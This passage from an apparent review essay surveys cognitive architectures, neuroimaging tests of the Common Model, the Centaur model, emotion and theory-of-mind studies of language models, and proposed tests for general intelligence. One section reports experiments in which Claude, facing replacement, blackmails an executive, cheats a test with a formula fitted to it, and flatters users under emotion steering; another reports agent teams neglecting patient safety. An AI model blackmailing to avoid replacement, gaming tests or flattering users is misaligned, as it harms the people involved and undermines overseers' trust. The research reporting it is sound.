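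ACT-R's memory equations imply that readers slow down when a word depends on another word much earlier in the sentence, and that readers with a small working memory slow down most. *When High-Capacity Readers Slow Down and Low-Capacity Readers Speed Up* reports no such overall slowdown, and no setting of ACT-R's parameters could reproduce the pattern. The researchers suggested that people may give up early on recalling very weak items, so they proposed changing the theory instead of adjusting its parameters.

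Modellers can also avoid fitting parameters. *A computational cognitive model of self-efficacy and daily adherence in mHealth* describes an ACT-R model of whether people complete their daily exercises. The model used settings consistent with other ACT-R models and still predicted success rates with a typical error of about 8 percentage points. The psychologists Pitt and Myung recommend judging models by how well they generalise to new data, as Lebiere and colleagues did with the students.

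This is a convincing defence of ACT-R as a theory of memory, but not as a theory of general intelligence. A model can make risky, accurate predictions about recall and still be unable to do anything its modeller did not prepare it for.

### Matching the brain

If the Common Model of Cognition describes how minds like ours work, its structure should also be visible in the brain. *Empirical Evidence from Neuroimaging Data for a Standard Model of the Mind* was a preliminary test using brain scans from four tasks. *Analysis of the Human Connectome Data*, by Stocco, Sibert and colleagues, then used scans of 200 people doing seven tasks.

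Their scanner data record blood flow, which rises in busy parts of the brain. The researchers matched each component of the Common Model to a region, such as working memory to the prefrontal cortex and procedural memory to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. They then treated the model's arrows as claims about which regions directly influence which others. In its simplest form, the method, called dynamic causal modelling, uses the equation

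dy/dt = Ay + Cx

Here y is the activity in the regions, x is what happens in the task, C describes how the task drives each region, and A describes how strongly each region influences the others. If a design has no arrow from perception to action, the corresponding entry in A is fixed at zero. The researchers estimate the remaining strengths for each design and work out which design best explains the scans.

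Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022), in *The Structured Mind at Rest*, describe the six rival designs. Three are hubs, in which all information passes through one component, either working memory, procedural memory or long-term memory. The other three are chains that run from perception through long-term memory and working memory to action, with procedural memory in second, third or fourth place. The Common Model explained the scans far better than any of them, in each task and overall. Sibert and colleagues found that it also did best for 168 people resting in the scanner.

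This is a strong result against those six rivals, but the method can only rank the designs that researchers give it. Sibert and colleagues acknowledge that the Common Model is roughly a hub design, with working memory in the middle and an extra link from perception to action. That link is therefore the main difference between the Common Model and its closest rival. The rivals also represent general types of layout, not competing architectures such as ACT-R. The Common Model's three creators co-wrote the 200-person study.

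Hake, Sibert and Stocco addressed the first problem with a method that doesn't start from a design. It connects two regions when past activity in one helps predict later activity in the other. According to *Inferring a cognitive architecture from multi-task neuroimaging data*, the resulting network shares many connections with the Common Model. The study used the same scans, though, so it checks the method but not the data.

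The Common Model also leaves important details open, such as whether the basal ganglia send signals directly to the prefrontal cortex or control how much gets through from other regions. *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI* (Wapstra, Ketola and colleagues, 2022) compared these two versions in 70 people with Parkinson's disease and 41 without. The second version fitted better, but the estimated control was stronger in the patients, and the researchers had expected it to be weaker. Both versions are compatible with the Common Model, so neither result could have counted against it.

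Rosenbloom points out that the Common Model made its predictions about the brain while containing no knowledge and having no working implementation. That is impressive for a theory of brain organisation, but it also means that something unable to perform any task passed the brain test. Passing it therefore can't show that a machine built this way would be generally intelligent.

Spaun, built by Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo, copies the brain in more detail. It has 2.5 million simulated neurons in subsystems that resemble the prefrontal cortex, the basal ganglia and other regions. It can recognise numbers, remember them, work out how a sequence continues and write its answers with a robotic arm. This range is remarkable for a network of simulated neurons but far narrower than that of Soar agents, which have no simulated neurons. A defender could attribute the gap to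 Spaun's size, since a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, but Spaun's closer resemblance to the brain has not yet made it more general.

### Centaur: predicting people at scale

Newell once suggested writing a single program that could follow the instructions for many different experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, came close to this by training a model, Centaur, instead of designing one. They described 160 psychology experiments in ordinary language, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the total.

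The table gives the typical probability that each model assigned to the choice a person actually made, which I have converted from the study's scores:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialist psychological model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Choice among three options, new to Centaur | 66% | 54% | 38% |
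| Logical reasoning, new to Centaur | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur beat the specialist models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. It also predicted response times better, although it was trained only on choices.

The comparison somewhat favours Centaur, because each specialist model had one set of parameters for everybody, whereas Centaur could adapt to each participant by reading their earlier choices. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that most of the experiments concern learning and decision-making, that most participants came from Western, educated populations, and that they had to leave out experiments that could not be described in words.

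Rosenbloom's criticism is more basic. He grants that this kind of training can ease the usual trade-off between breadth and accuracy, but he argues that a theory should consist of general principles, and Centaur's knowledge is a mass of numbers. Newell wanted a unified theory because he wanted to understand the mind, and a system that predicts people's behavior without explaining it meets only part of that goal.

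Binz and colleagues agree that turning Centaur into a unified theory is the next step, and show how Centaur might help. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A language model proposed that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert only to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule got wrong, in which people picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of counting ratings and following the best expert. The new model fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur and is interpretable.

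Centaur also shows that a model can become more like people without becoming more generally capable. Its training made it much better at predicting people, but its scores on standard tests of ability stayed about the same. Its breadth came from Llama, which was already broad before Binz and colleagues trained it on data from any experiment. Llama also predicted people almost as well as the specialist models did before that training. A broad system may therefore pick up some human habits by learning from human writing, but that is no reason to expect a narrow system to become broad by copying them.

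### Must a general system resemble people?

Matching people sometimes requires making a system worse at its task. *AI-augmented ACT-R modeling in real interfaces* compares two ACT-R models of people working in Excel, one that performs perfectly and one that makes human slips. The model with slips matched people's completion times much more closely, with a typical error of 17 seconds per subtask instead of 29, but the perfect model would be the better choice for getting the work done. Similarly, with five attempts and no noise, the Soar word-puzzle model could solve about 63 of the 144 puzzles using the Human Brain Cloud links, more than people solve in 15 seconds. Schatz and colleagues limited it to three attempts to match human performance.

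Eikelboom and colleagues (2021) argue that human intelligence is only one of many possible forms of general intelligence. They expect AI systems to have fundamentally different abilities from biological systems for now, and warn against treating human-like intelligence as the standard for AI. They would rather ask which human limitations a machine could make up for. This view is compatible with tests of AGI that use human scores as a baseline.

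The Common Model doesn't contradict it either. Its creators claim to describe "human-like minds", and Laird calls it a specification for architectures meant for human-like cognition, so a general system that works quite differently would not refute the model. Some later descriptions are less careful. Wapstra and colleagues call it "a consensus architecture for general intelligence", a much larger claim that scans of human brains cannot support.

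There is still a good argument for some resemblance to people, because some human traits may be sensible responses to problems that any general agent would face. Lebiere and colleagues trace biases to the architecture, people's strategies and the task. In their later tasks, participants divided resources among the four groups and scored whatever they had given to the right one. If the true chances are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, putting everything on the likeliest group earns 40 points on average, while dividing resources in proportion earns only 30. Most people hedged anyway, which Lebiere and colleagues call a bias in a world of exact calculations but a robust strategy for decisions such as saving for retirement, where the estimates themselves may be wrong.

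An agent that often has unreliable estimates would have good reason to hedge too. Similar reasoning applies to Anderson's argument that memory should favour what a person is likely to need, and to Wang's claim that a shortage of knowledge and time produces human-like errors. Matching people on traits like these is some evidence that a design handles the general problem, whereas matching the 50-millisecond cycle of thought or the slips people make with a mouse is evidence about human bodies and brains.

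Researchers could test whether resembling people makes an architecture more general by building two versions that differ in a single human trait, such as Soar with and without a small working memory like ACT-R's. Both versions would start with the same knowledge, and an instructor would teach them the same new tasks. If the more human-like version learned a wider range of tasks, AGI designers would have a reason to copy the trait. If it only made more human-like mistakes, the trait would be useful to psychologists but not to AGI designers.

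## Do social and emotional abilities need mechanisms of their own?

Emotion and the understanding of other people are among the most disputed of the human traits that an AGI designer might copy. LIDA, MicroPsi and EMA have parts made for emotion, and leading designers of Soar, ACT-R and Sigma have proposed an emotion module for the Common Model. Nobody built anything similar into large language models, so whatever social and emotional ability they have came from training. If that ability matches people's, a general mind does not need special parts for it. Burnell and colleagues lean this way, classing social cognition as a composite of faculties such as perception, memory and reasoning.

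"Emotional ability" covers several abilities that can occur separately. A nurse might recognise that a patient is frightened, express sympathy, and check the chart again because of her own worry, which she probably also feels. An actor can express grief without feeling any, so success at one of these abilities is weak evidence about the others.

### Recognising emotions

*The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model*, an early study of the question, distinguishes emotional competence that engineers train into a narrow system from competence that emerges in a general one. The best evidence for the second kind comes from *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025), in which six models, including ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3, took five tests that psychologists use on people. In one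 question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In another, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before the test-taker's next meeting, and the test-taker chooses what to do.

| What the test asks | Models | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which emotion a situation would produce | 78% | 60% |
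| Which two emotions a longer story describes | 85% | 67% |
| What somebody in a distressing situation should do | 78% | 52% |
| How to think about an upsetting event at work | 86% | 56% |
| How to deal with an upset colleague or client | 75% | 45% |

The models averaged 81% on the tests, and people averaged 56%. The human average comes from the older studies that validated the tests, mostly on students, so it describes a convenience sample rather than adults in general. Still, every model beat that average by more than one standard deviation, a gap too large for the sample alone to explain.

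The answer key for the first test comes from appraisal theory, so a high score shows that a model can match situations to the emotions the theory predicts. EMA's designers had to write these links into a table of patterns, whereas the language models learned them from text. *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents* combined the two approaches by having GPT-3.5 appraise each situation before answering the same test. The model's performance depended on the prompting strategy. Later models did well with only the original instructions, and o1 reached 85%.

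Some of the questions are also available online, so the models may have seen them during training. Schlegel and colleagues did not test the models on unseen questions, but they had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, which 467 people took alongside the originals. Raters judged that 88% of the new scenes were not close copies of any original. People scored 63% on the new versions and 62% on the originals. These overall scores were close partly by luck, because differences on individual tests cancelled out. On one test people scored 93% on ChatGPT's version and 69% on the original, and on another they scored 47% and 68%. ChatGPT can evidently write plausible emotional situations with sensible answers, but it does not control their difficulty well.

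I would take this as settling the matter for emotions described in words: recognising them needs no special machinery.

However, the tests describe each situation in a few clear sentences, and real conversation seldom comes with such a description. According to research that Schlegel and colleagues cite, software trained specifically on faces and voices now recognises emotions about as accurately as people do, so the remaining difficulty is mostly knowing the person and the history.

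### Predicting what other people believe

Theory-of-mind tests have a longer and more mixed record. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes how Michal Kosinski had an assistant write 40 new false-belief stories, so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman then showed that small changes to such stories could make models fail. In a standard story, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the popcorn was visible, GPT-3.5 often still predicted that the person would expect chocolate, seemingly because it was responding to the story's familiar pattern.

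Newer models are less easily misled by altered stories. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories with the kinds of changes Ullman made, because recent models may have been trained on his originals. They compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, and the reasoning models coped consistently better with reworded questions. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to the models finding the right answer more reliably, not to a new kind of social reasoning. If training on problems with checkable answers also improves performance on stories about people who hold false beliefs, that is some evidence that social abilities don't need mechanisms of their own, although the models they compared differed in other ways too.

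*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 openly available models and found that larger ones are more sensitive to what a character knows. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, concludes that the best models match people on many of these tests, but that simple changes of format can still lower their scores.

Researchers have also looked for the mechanism inside the models. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) worked mainly with a mid-sized Qwen model. They found one group of components that detects when a representation no longer matches the world, and a second group, later in the network, that retrieves the answer. Other representations besides beliefs can go out of date. If somebody photographs Ben's keys on the hook and Ann then moves them, the photograph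 is wrong in the same way as Ben's belief. The researchers included false photographs among their comparison tasks, and concluded that general-purpose mechanisms contribute a good deal to success on false-belief stories. They leave open whether the model also has belief-specific mechanisms.

This fits the ACT-R account of false belief, in which a few learned strategies use the same memory as everything else. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) similarly finds that the model handles nested beliefs, such as what Ann thinks Ben thinks, with the same part it uses for simple ones.

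Adults who know where an object really is tend to overestimate the chance that a mistaken person will look there, as a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. A system that gets a perfect score by always giving the textbook answer may therefore be worse at predicting real people.

### Acting on what other people believe

Most of these tests ask a question about a character and mark the answer. In *Position* (2024), Matthew Riemer and colleagues objected that this measures "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, whereas people usually want "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. For example, a model could correctly predict that its partner in rock-paper-scissors will always play rock, yet keep playing scissors. Riemer's group had models play simple games against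 very simple partners, and found cases of good prediction with poor adaptation and cases of the reverse. *DialToM* (2026), which builds a dialogue test on this distinction, argues that we can't assume a language model's choices are consistent with its predictions, whereas we more or less can with a person.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether a model can bring about a belief in somebody else by planning and acting. The published differences between models imply these success rates on its false-belief tasks:

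| Participant | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 80% |
| People | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% |

At least one model outperformed people at this without any designed social mechanisms, while others of roughly the same generation fell well short.

Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, put the two abilities side by side. Their agents work in a simulated house, where each has private information, access to only some rooms and a limited number of messages. One agent might put a bowl on a table in a room that its partner cannot enter, although the partner has to know about the bowl to do its own part. At the end, the researchers check whether the agents finished the job and also ask each one what the others know. Each task was attempted three times, and these are average success rates for four of the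 seven models:

| Model | Standard tasks: finished | Standard tasks: belief questions | Hard tasks: finished | Hard tasks: belief questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise the hard tasks, where no model finished any task on all three attempts, although the models answered 45% of the belief questions. The low completion was partly a result of how the tasks were made, because a program generated them mostly from examples that leading models had already failed to finish. On the standard tasks, the two Gemini models were better at acting on what their partners knew than at reporting it.

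The failures are still real. The researchers accepted a task only after checking that agents could finish it when they all had the same information, so moving the objects was not the obstacle. Juneja's group read a sample of the failures and traced 93% to breakdowns in coordination, such as not sharing a fact the partner needed or sending one of their limited messages to the wrong agent.

### Expressing care

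Language models are good at producing sympathetic words. In a study that Schlegel and colleagues cite, raters judged ChatGPT's answers to medical questions from an online forum to be better and more empathetic than doctors' answers.

A reader's belief about who wrote a message also matters. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak reported in 2024 that messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by other people, but that people felt less heard once they learned that a message came from AI. Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this belief alone. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, people described an emotional situation and received a supportive reply. An AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. Those participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive. The gap came mainly from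 replies that stressed sharing the person's feelings and caring about them.

Adding an emotion module to a model would do little to change the readers' reactions, which depended on what they believed about the writer. For an AGI that only has to comfort people, learned expression already produces good enough wording, but people also seem to want the words to come from someone who means them.

### Emotions that change what a model does

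Fear in LIDA and modulators in MicroPsi exist to change behaviour, but a language model might describe fear accurately without anything similar happening inside it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether something similar happens in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, such as calm or desperation. For each emotion, they recorded the network's internal activity on the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions, which left a characteristic pattern for that emotion.

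The patterns respond to meaning and not just to emotional words. When the researchers varied the dose in a message about taking a painkiller, from safe to dangerous, the patterns changed with it. In the more important experiment, they strengthened or weakened a pattern while the model was working and observed what it did. In one scenario, the model plays a company's email assistant and finds out that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, it has to write a program to add up a list faster than is possible, and it can cheat with a formula that works only on lists like those in the test.

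| Behaviour | No change | More "desperate" | Less "calm" | More "calm" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blackmails the executive | 22% | 72% | 66% | 0% |
| Cheats on the program | 30% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The blackmail runs used an earlier version of the model, because the finished one too often recognised the scenario as a test. The effects weren't limited to misconduct. Strengthening "loving" made the model flatter people and go along with their delusions, and weakening it made the replies harsh. Strengthening "blissful" on an activity increased the model's preference for it, and strengthening "hostile" reduced it. Strengthening "desperate" sometimes made the model cheat while its tone stayed composed.

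A learned system can thus contain something that does part of the job designers give to emotion, even though no designer put it there. MicroPsi's modulators are lasting settings, so an angry agent stays angry for a while, whereas the patterns in Claude mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that Claude may look up earlier emotional content as needed instead of staying in a mood. Claude also differs from MicroPsi in using the same patterns for itself, the user and any character in a story.

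The experiments show that these patterns influence the model's behavior, but not that they improve it. In EMA, fear makes an agent look for information or make a plan, whereas desperation in these experiments mostly led to bad decisions, presumably because the model had learned how desperate people behave. Nobody has yet reported whether a model without these patterns would be less capable, which is what an AGI designer needs to know. *How emotions affect LLMs*, a comment from Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, calls it debatable whether such work can teach us about emotion in brains.

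### Agents in groups

People also use social ability to work together, and models that behave well alone can be surprisingly bad at this. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so the program must catch at least 27. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each costs $1,445 on average, so the models cannot meet both goals and have to decide which to sacrifice.

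A team of one manager and eight programmers prioritized saving money much more than a single agent running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. But greater capability does not reliably widen the gap. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

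Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to read the agents' records. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing sick patients, and to fix the problem if they discovered it. Those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The most dependable remedy was for the manager to write a safety document and put one programmer in charge of safety, with permission to change any file.

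*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that each serve a different person and share a scarce resource. In one setting, researchers' agents share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result when one agent served all the researchers, but 30% when each researcher had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%.

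Failures in their clinic setting look a lot like the gap between knowing and acting. Urgent patients, each with an agent, phone a fully booked clinic, and someone with a routine appointment has to move. When the facts arrived over several calls, Opus 5's agents failed to book some patients in time, and in 57% of those cases the responsible agent already had every relevant fact. Telling the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives, and book before ending the call raised success from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent without those instructions.

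In a third setting, agents arrange group meals and trips, and one user makes a special request. Some failures there had a more mundane cause. The message with the request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had often not read it before ordering. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% honoured the request, compared with 45.5% when rerun without the block.

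The failures of these AI teams don't show that the agents lack a social module. A single agent running the same model gives patient safety more weight than a team does, partly because it sees everything. People, who have all the social emotions, also leave problems to each other. John Darley and Bibb Latané found in 1968 that people are slower to help in an emergency when they think others have noticed it too. Designers repaired the AI teams by adding clear roles, procedures and checks around the agents, as organisations do with people, rather than by building new structure inside them.

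### The argument from the body

The neurologist Antonio Damasio offers the best-known argument that something essential is still missing. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he describes a patient he calls Elliot, whose frontal lobes were damaged by a tumour and the operation to remove it. Elliot's intelligence remained intact, and in laboratory tests of social reasoning he could list sensible ways to handle an awkward situation and foresee their consequences. But in real life he made ruinous decisions about money, work and marriage, and he seemed to feel very little about any of it. Damasio proposes that past experience attaches bodily feelings, which he calls somatic markers, to options, and that without them a person can reason endlessly and still choose badly.

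Elliot most clearly illustrates the difference between passing a test about emotion and being guided by emotion. He would probably have done well on some of Schlegel's questions.

Damasio's group supported the idea with a card game in which two decks pay well but lose money overall, while the other two pay modestly but make money overall. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, apparently before they could explain what was wrong with it. Patients like Elliot did not, and they kept choosing the bad decks. Tiago Maia and James McClelland weakened this evidence in 2004 when they questioned players more carefully and found that most already knew which decks were better by the time they chose well. The feeling may therefore accompany the knowledge rather than replace it.

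Damasio's later work ties feeling to staying alive. A living body has to keep its temperature, water and blood sugar within narrow limits or it dies. The brain monitors these conditions, and he regards feelings as how their state appears in the mind, so that things can go well or badly for the creature itself. A language model has no such limits to stay within. In 2019 Kingson Man and Damasio therefore proposed robots that are made of soft, vulnerable materials and must look after themselves.

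The emotion module that Rosenbloom and colleagues propose for the Common Model would suit this picture fairly well. It receives signals from the body and sends signals back, so a spoken threat readies the body to respond, even though recognizing the threat requires reasoning. A system without a body could still run the module, but without one of its main inputs.

The steering experiments give defenders of learned systems a good reply to the part of Damasio's argument about guidance. They show that emotion patterns affect a model's choices, so a language model is not simply like Elliot. But the patterns are not connected to the model's own condition. The email assistant's "desperation" fits a character who is about to be replaced, and the model would produce it just as readily for a character in a novel. The nearest thing to a bodily need in the Anthropic study is the limit on how much text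 the model may process. During a long programming job, the "happy" pattern weakened when Claude registered how much of its allowance it had used, but running out would have ended only the task.

The experiments don't show whether machines feel anything. Sofroniew and colleagues say that functional emotions do not imply subjective experience, and there is no agreed test for experience in machines. MicroPsi's robot has needs that it must regulate, but they are numbers in a program, and researchers disagree about whether regulating numbers could ever be enough for feeling or whether the risk has to be physical. Experiments could, however, test whether real stakes improve judgement, as Damasio claims, or whether a creature only needs information about its stakes. Two robots could run the same model and receive the same reports about battery and damage, which would describe the actual state of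 one robot and an invented state of the other. If Damasio is right, the first robot should come to make better decisions even where the reports themselves are no help.

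## How to test for general intelligence

An experiment like the one with the two robots can settle a claim about one ability, but general intelligence involves a broad range of abilities. An agent may succeed at a single task because it has a good architecture, because its builders gave it the right knowledge, or because the task happens to suit it.

TacAir-Soar's simulated pilots are weaker evidence for Soar than they seem, because people wrote their rules by hand and military pilots follow procedures that an expert can state, which suits a rule-based architecture. To isolate Soar's contribution, somebody would have to give another architecture the same knowledge. This is awkward in practice, because a modeller would have to rewrite rules made for Soar's unlimited working memory to fit ACT-R's few buffers.

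Langley and colleagues want comparisons of agents to control for the task and for the amount of knowledge people encoded. They expect experiments that trace the source of an agent's success to teach researchers far more than "simplistic competitions". For example, suppose, with invented scores, that agent A gets 80 on a task and agent B gets 60. When their builders remove the hand-written knowledge, A falls to 20 and B to 35. A's lead came from its hand-written knowledge, and B has the more useful architecture, at least for that task.

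### Newell's list as an exam

Newell proposed judging a theory against everything a mind has to do. He complained that theories of short-term memory never showed how a person with such a limited memory could function intelligently. In 2003 John Anderson and Christian Lebiere turned Newell's two slightly different lists of requirements into a "Newell Test" with twelve criteria. They suggested a way to check each one, then graded their own theory, ACT-R, and classical connectionism, the psychological research of the 1980s and 1990s that modelled thought with small neural networks.

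| Criterion | Connectionism | ACT-R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flexible behaviour | Mixed | Better |
| Acting in real time | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behaviour | Better | Better |
| Using vast knowledge | Worse | Mixed |
| Coping with a changing world | Mixed | Better |
| Combining different knowledge | Worse | Mixed |
| Natural language | Better | Worse |
| Consciousness | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Better | Better |
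| Development | Better | Worse |
| Evolution | Worst | Worst |
| Working in a brain | Best | Worse |

If "worst" counts as 1 and "best" as 5, both theories average exactly 3.0, but they are good at different things, and a single total would hide that.

Some of the proposed checks are still sensible. To test language, a theory's model would read a passage and answer questions about it, as in a school comprehension test. To test whether it can cope with a changing world, it would have to act somewhere its designers do not control, as Soar's pilots did in a simulation with 5,000 participants, some of them human. Anderson and Lebiere also replaced Newell's requirement that a mind use symbols with a requirement that it be able to combine different kinds of knowledge, because requiring a particular mechanism would have decided the comparison between theories in advance. They added that a modeller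 can always rig a system to draw one particular inference. The hard part is getting a single system to draw every ordinary inference without preparing it for any of them.

The test's obvious weakness is that the graders had built one of the theories they graded, although they were willing to mark it down. *Poppering the Newell Test* (2004) makes a deeper objection, that the test emphasises what a theory should cover when it should try to exclude false predictions. A theory could earn a good mark for learning by modelling dozens of learning experiments, even if the same settings also predicted behaviour that nobody shows. This applies Roberts and Pashler's complaint about good fits to a whole theory. The commentary accepts Newell's list as the basis for a stricter test.

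An AGI designer would also object that the criteria concerning evolution and the brain matter to psychologists but do little to show whether a machine is capable. The designer would also point out that none of the twelve criteria covers emotion or dealing with other people, except through language.

### Laird's grades for Soar

Laird's 2022 list of abilities includes emotion and social life. He grades Soar on 15 abilities (he writes 16, but his numbering skips 8), taking nine from Newell's 1990 book and the rest from other sources. A grade of "yes" means that Soar agents achieve the ability to a significant extent, "partial" means that some agents have shown aspects of it, and "no" means that none has.

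| Grade | Abilities |
| --- | --- |
| Yes (8) | Flexible behaviour; pursuing goals; real-time action; rich environments; symbols; spatial and visual reasoning; many kinds of knowledge; reasoning about past and future |
| Partial (5) | Language; learning; living autonomously in a social community; metacognition; emotion |
| No (2) | A sense of self; core and commonsense knowledge |

Newell graded Soar himself in 1990 and gave it a "yes" for learning. Laird lowers this to "partial" because agents learn only if somebody designs them with learning in mind. He raises the grades for language and social life, which were both "no".

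Laird grades Soar "partial" on emotion because of experiments that used appraisals as a reward for reinforcement learning. He is not sure how much more an agent needs. He thinks it might only have to fake emotion when it deals with people, though emotion could also provide a general-purpose reward and mark situations that an agent has to cope with. On social life, Soar agents do well at autonomy, since they run without direct human control, but their community is limited to Rosie with its instructor and some agents that work in teams. Laird says it is unclear whether the missing element belongs to the architecture or to the agents' knowledge. The same problem makes TacAir-Soar hard to interpret, and it affects his own grades too.

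He also questions the "yes" grades, saying a harsher grader would rate many of Soar's abilities "partial" at best because success on a few tasks does not prove that an ability is broad. The partial grades combine evidence from different agents. Most of the evidence for language comes from Rosie and the evidence for emotion comes from the maze learner, so no single agent had to show both.

### Ten faculties and a profile

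Burnell and colleagues propose testing one system on everything. Eight of their ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and holding back an impulse. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Their procedure has three steps:

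1. Give the system a range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in format and difficulty, and pass an outside audit.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large sample of adults.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those adults the system outperforms. The ten percentages are its cognitive profile.

They published the method in March 2026 without a profile of any real system, so this one is invented. A language agent takes the tests along with 400 adults. On learning it outperforms 136 of them, or 34%. The whole profile is:

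| Faculty | Adults outperformed |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning | 93% |
| Problem solving | 90% |
| Generation | 88% |
| Attention | 71% |
| Executive functions | 66% |
| Perception | 62% |
| Metacognition | 58% |
| Social cognition | 57% |
| Memory | 45% |
| Learning | 34% |

The average is 66%, well above the typical adult. Burnell and colleagues would still conclude that the agent has significant weaknesses, because it falls below the median on memory and learning, and would expect it to struggle with some real work. For example, even if it reasons well, it may repeat a mistake on Tuesday that a user corrected on Monday. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real settings. One in the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

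The 57% for social cognition also needs an error margin, because generative systems can give very different answers to the same task. If repeated runs put the agent anywhere between 47% and 67%, nobody could tell whether it was above the median.

Burnell and colleagues present the ten faculties as a hypothesis. They think a system that is weak in one of them will fail at some tasks that most people can do, but they say researchers still have to show how each faculty affects real work. A profile also leaves out some things an employer would care about, including how fast the system responds and how readily it takes risks.

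### A single percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and gives a system a single score based on ten domains. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human abilities that psychologists developed mainly by studying which test scores rise and fall together. General intelligence is at the top, broad abilities are below it, and narrow ones such as induction or spatial scanning are at the bottom. Since around 2000, the makers of almost all the major individually administered intelligence tests have followed this theory, so Hendrycks and colleagues could adapt existing tests. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

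A single score makes progress easy to see but is hard to interpret. If the ten domains count equally, a system that scores 57% on every domain gets the same total as one that scores 95% on six domains and zero on the other four, even though the second system lacks four kinds of ability entirely. *A Definition of AGI* describes the models of its time as highly uneven, with long-term memory storage as a particular weakness, so their totals need to be reported with their scores in each domain.

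That weakness interests designers of architectures because a lasting memory for facts and events is among the first things they would build. The test can show that a model with a designed memory scores higher, but not whether a future model might learn to remember without one, so it is less useful for deciding whether to build one.

### Astra and the claim that AGI had arrived

These methods were available when the industry declared AGI in September 2026. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said that "AGI has arrived", and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society pointed out that neither named a definition or a test. On September 10 it compared Astra's results with the tests researchers had proposed over the years.

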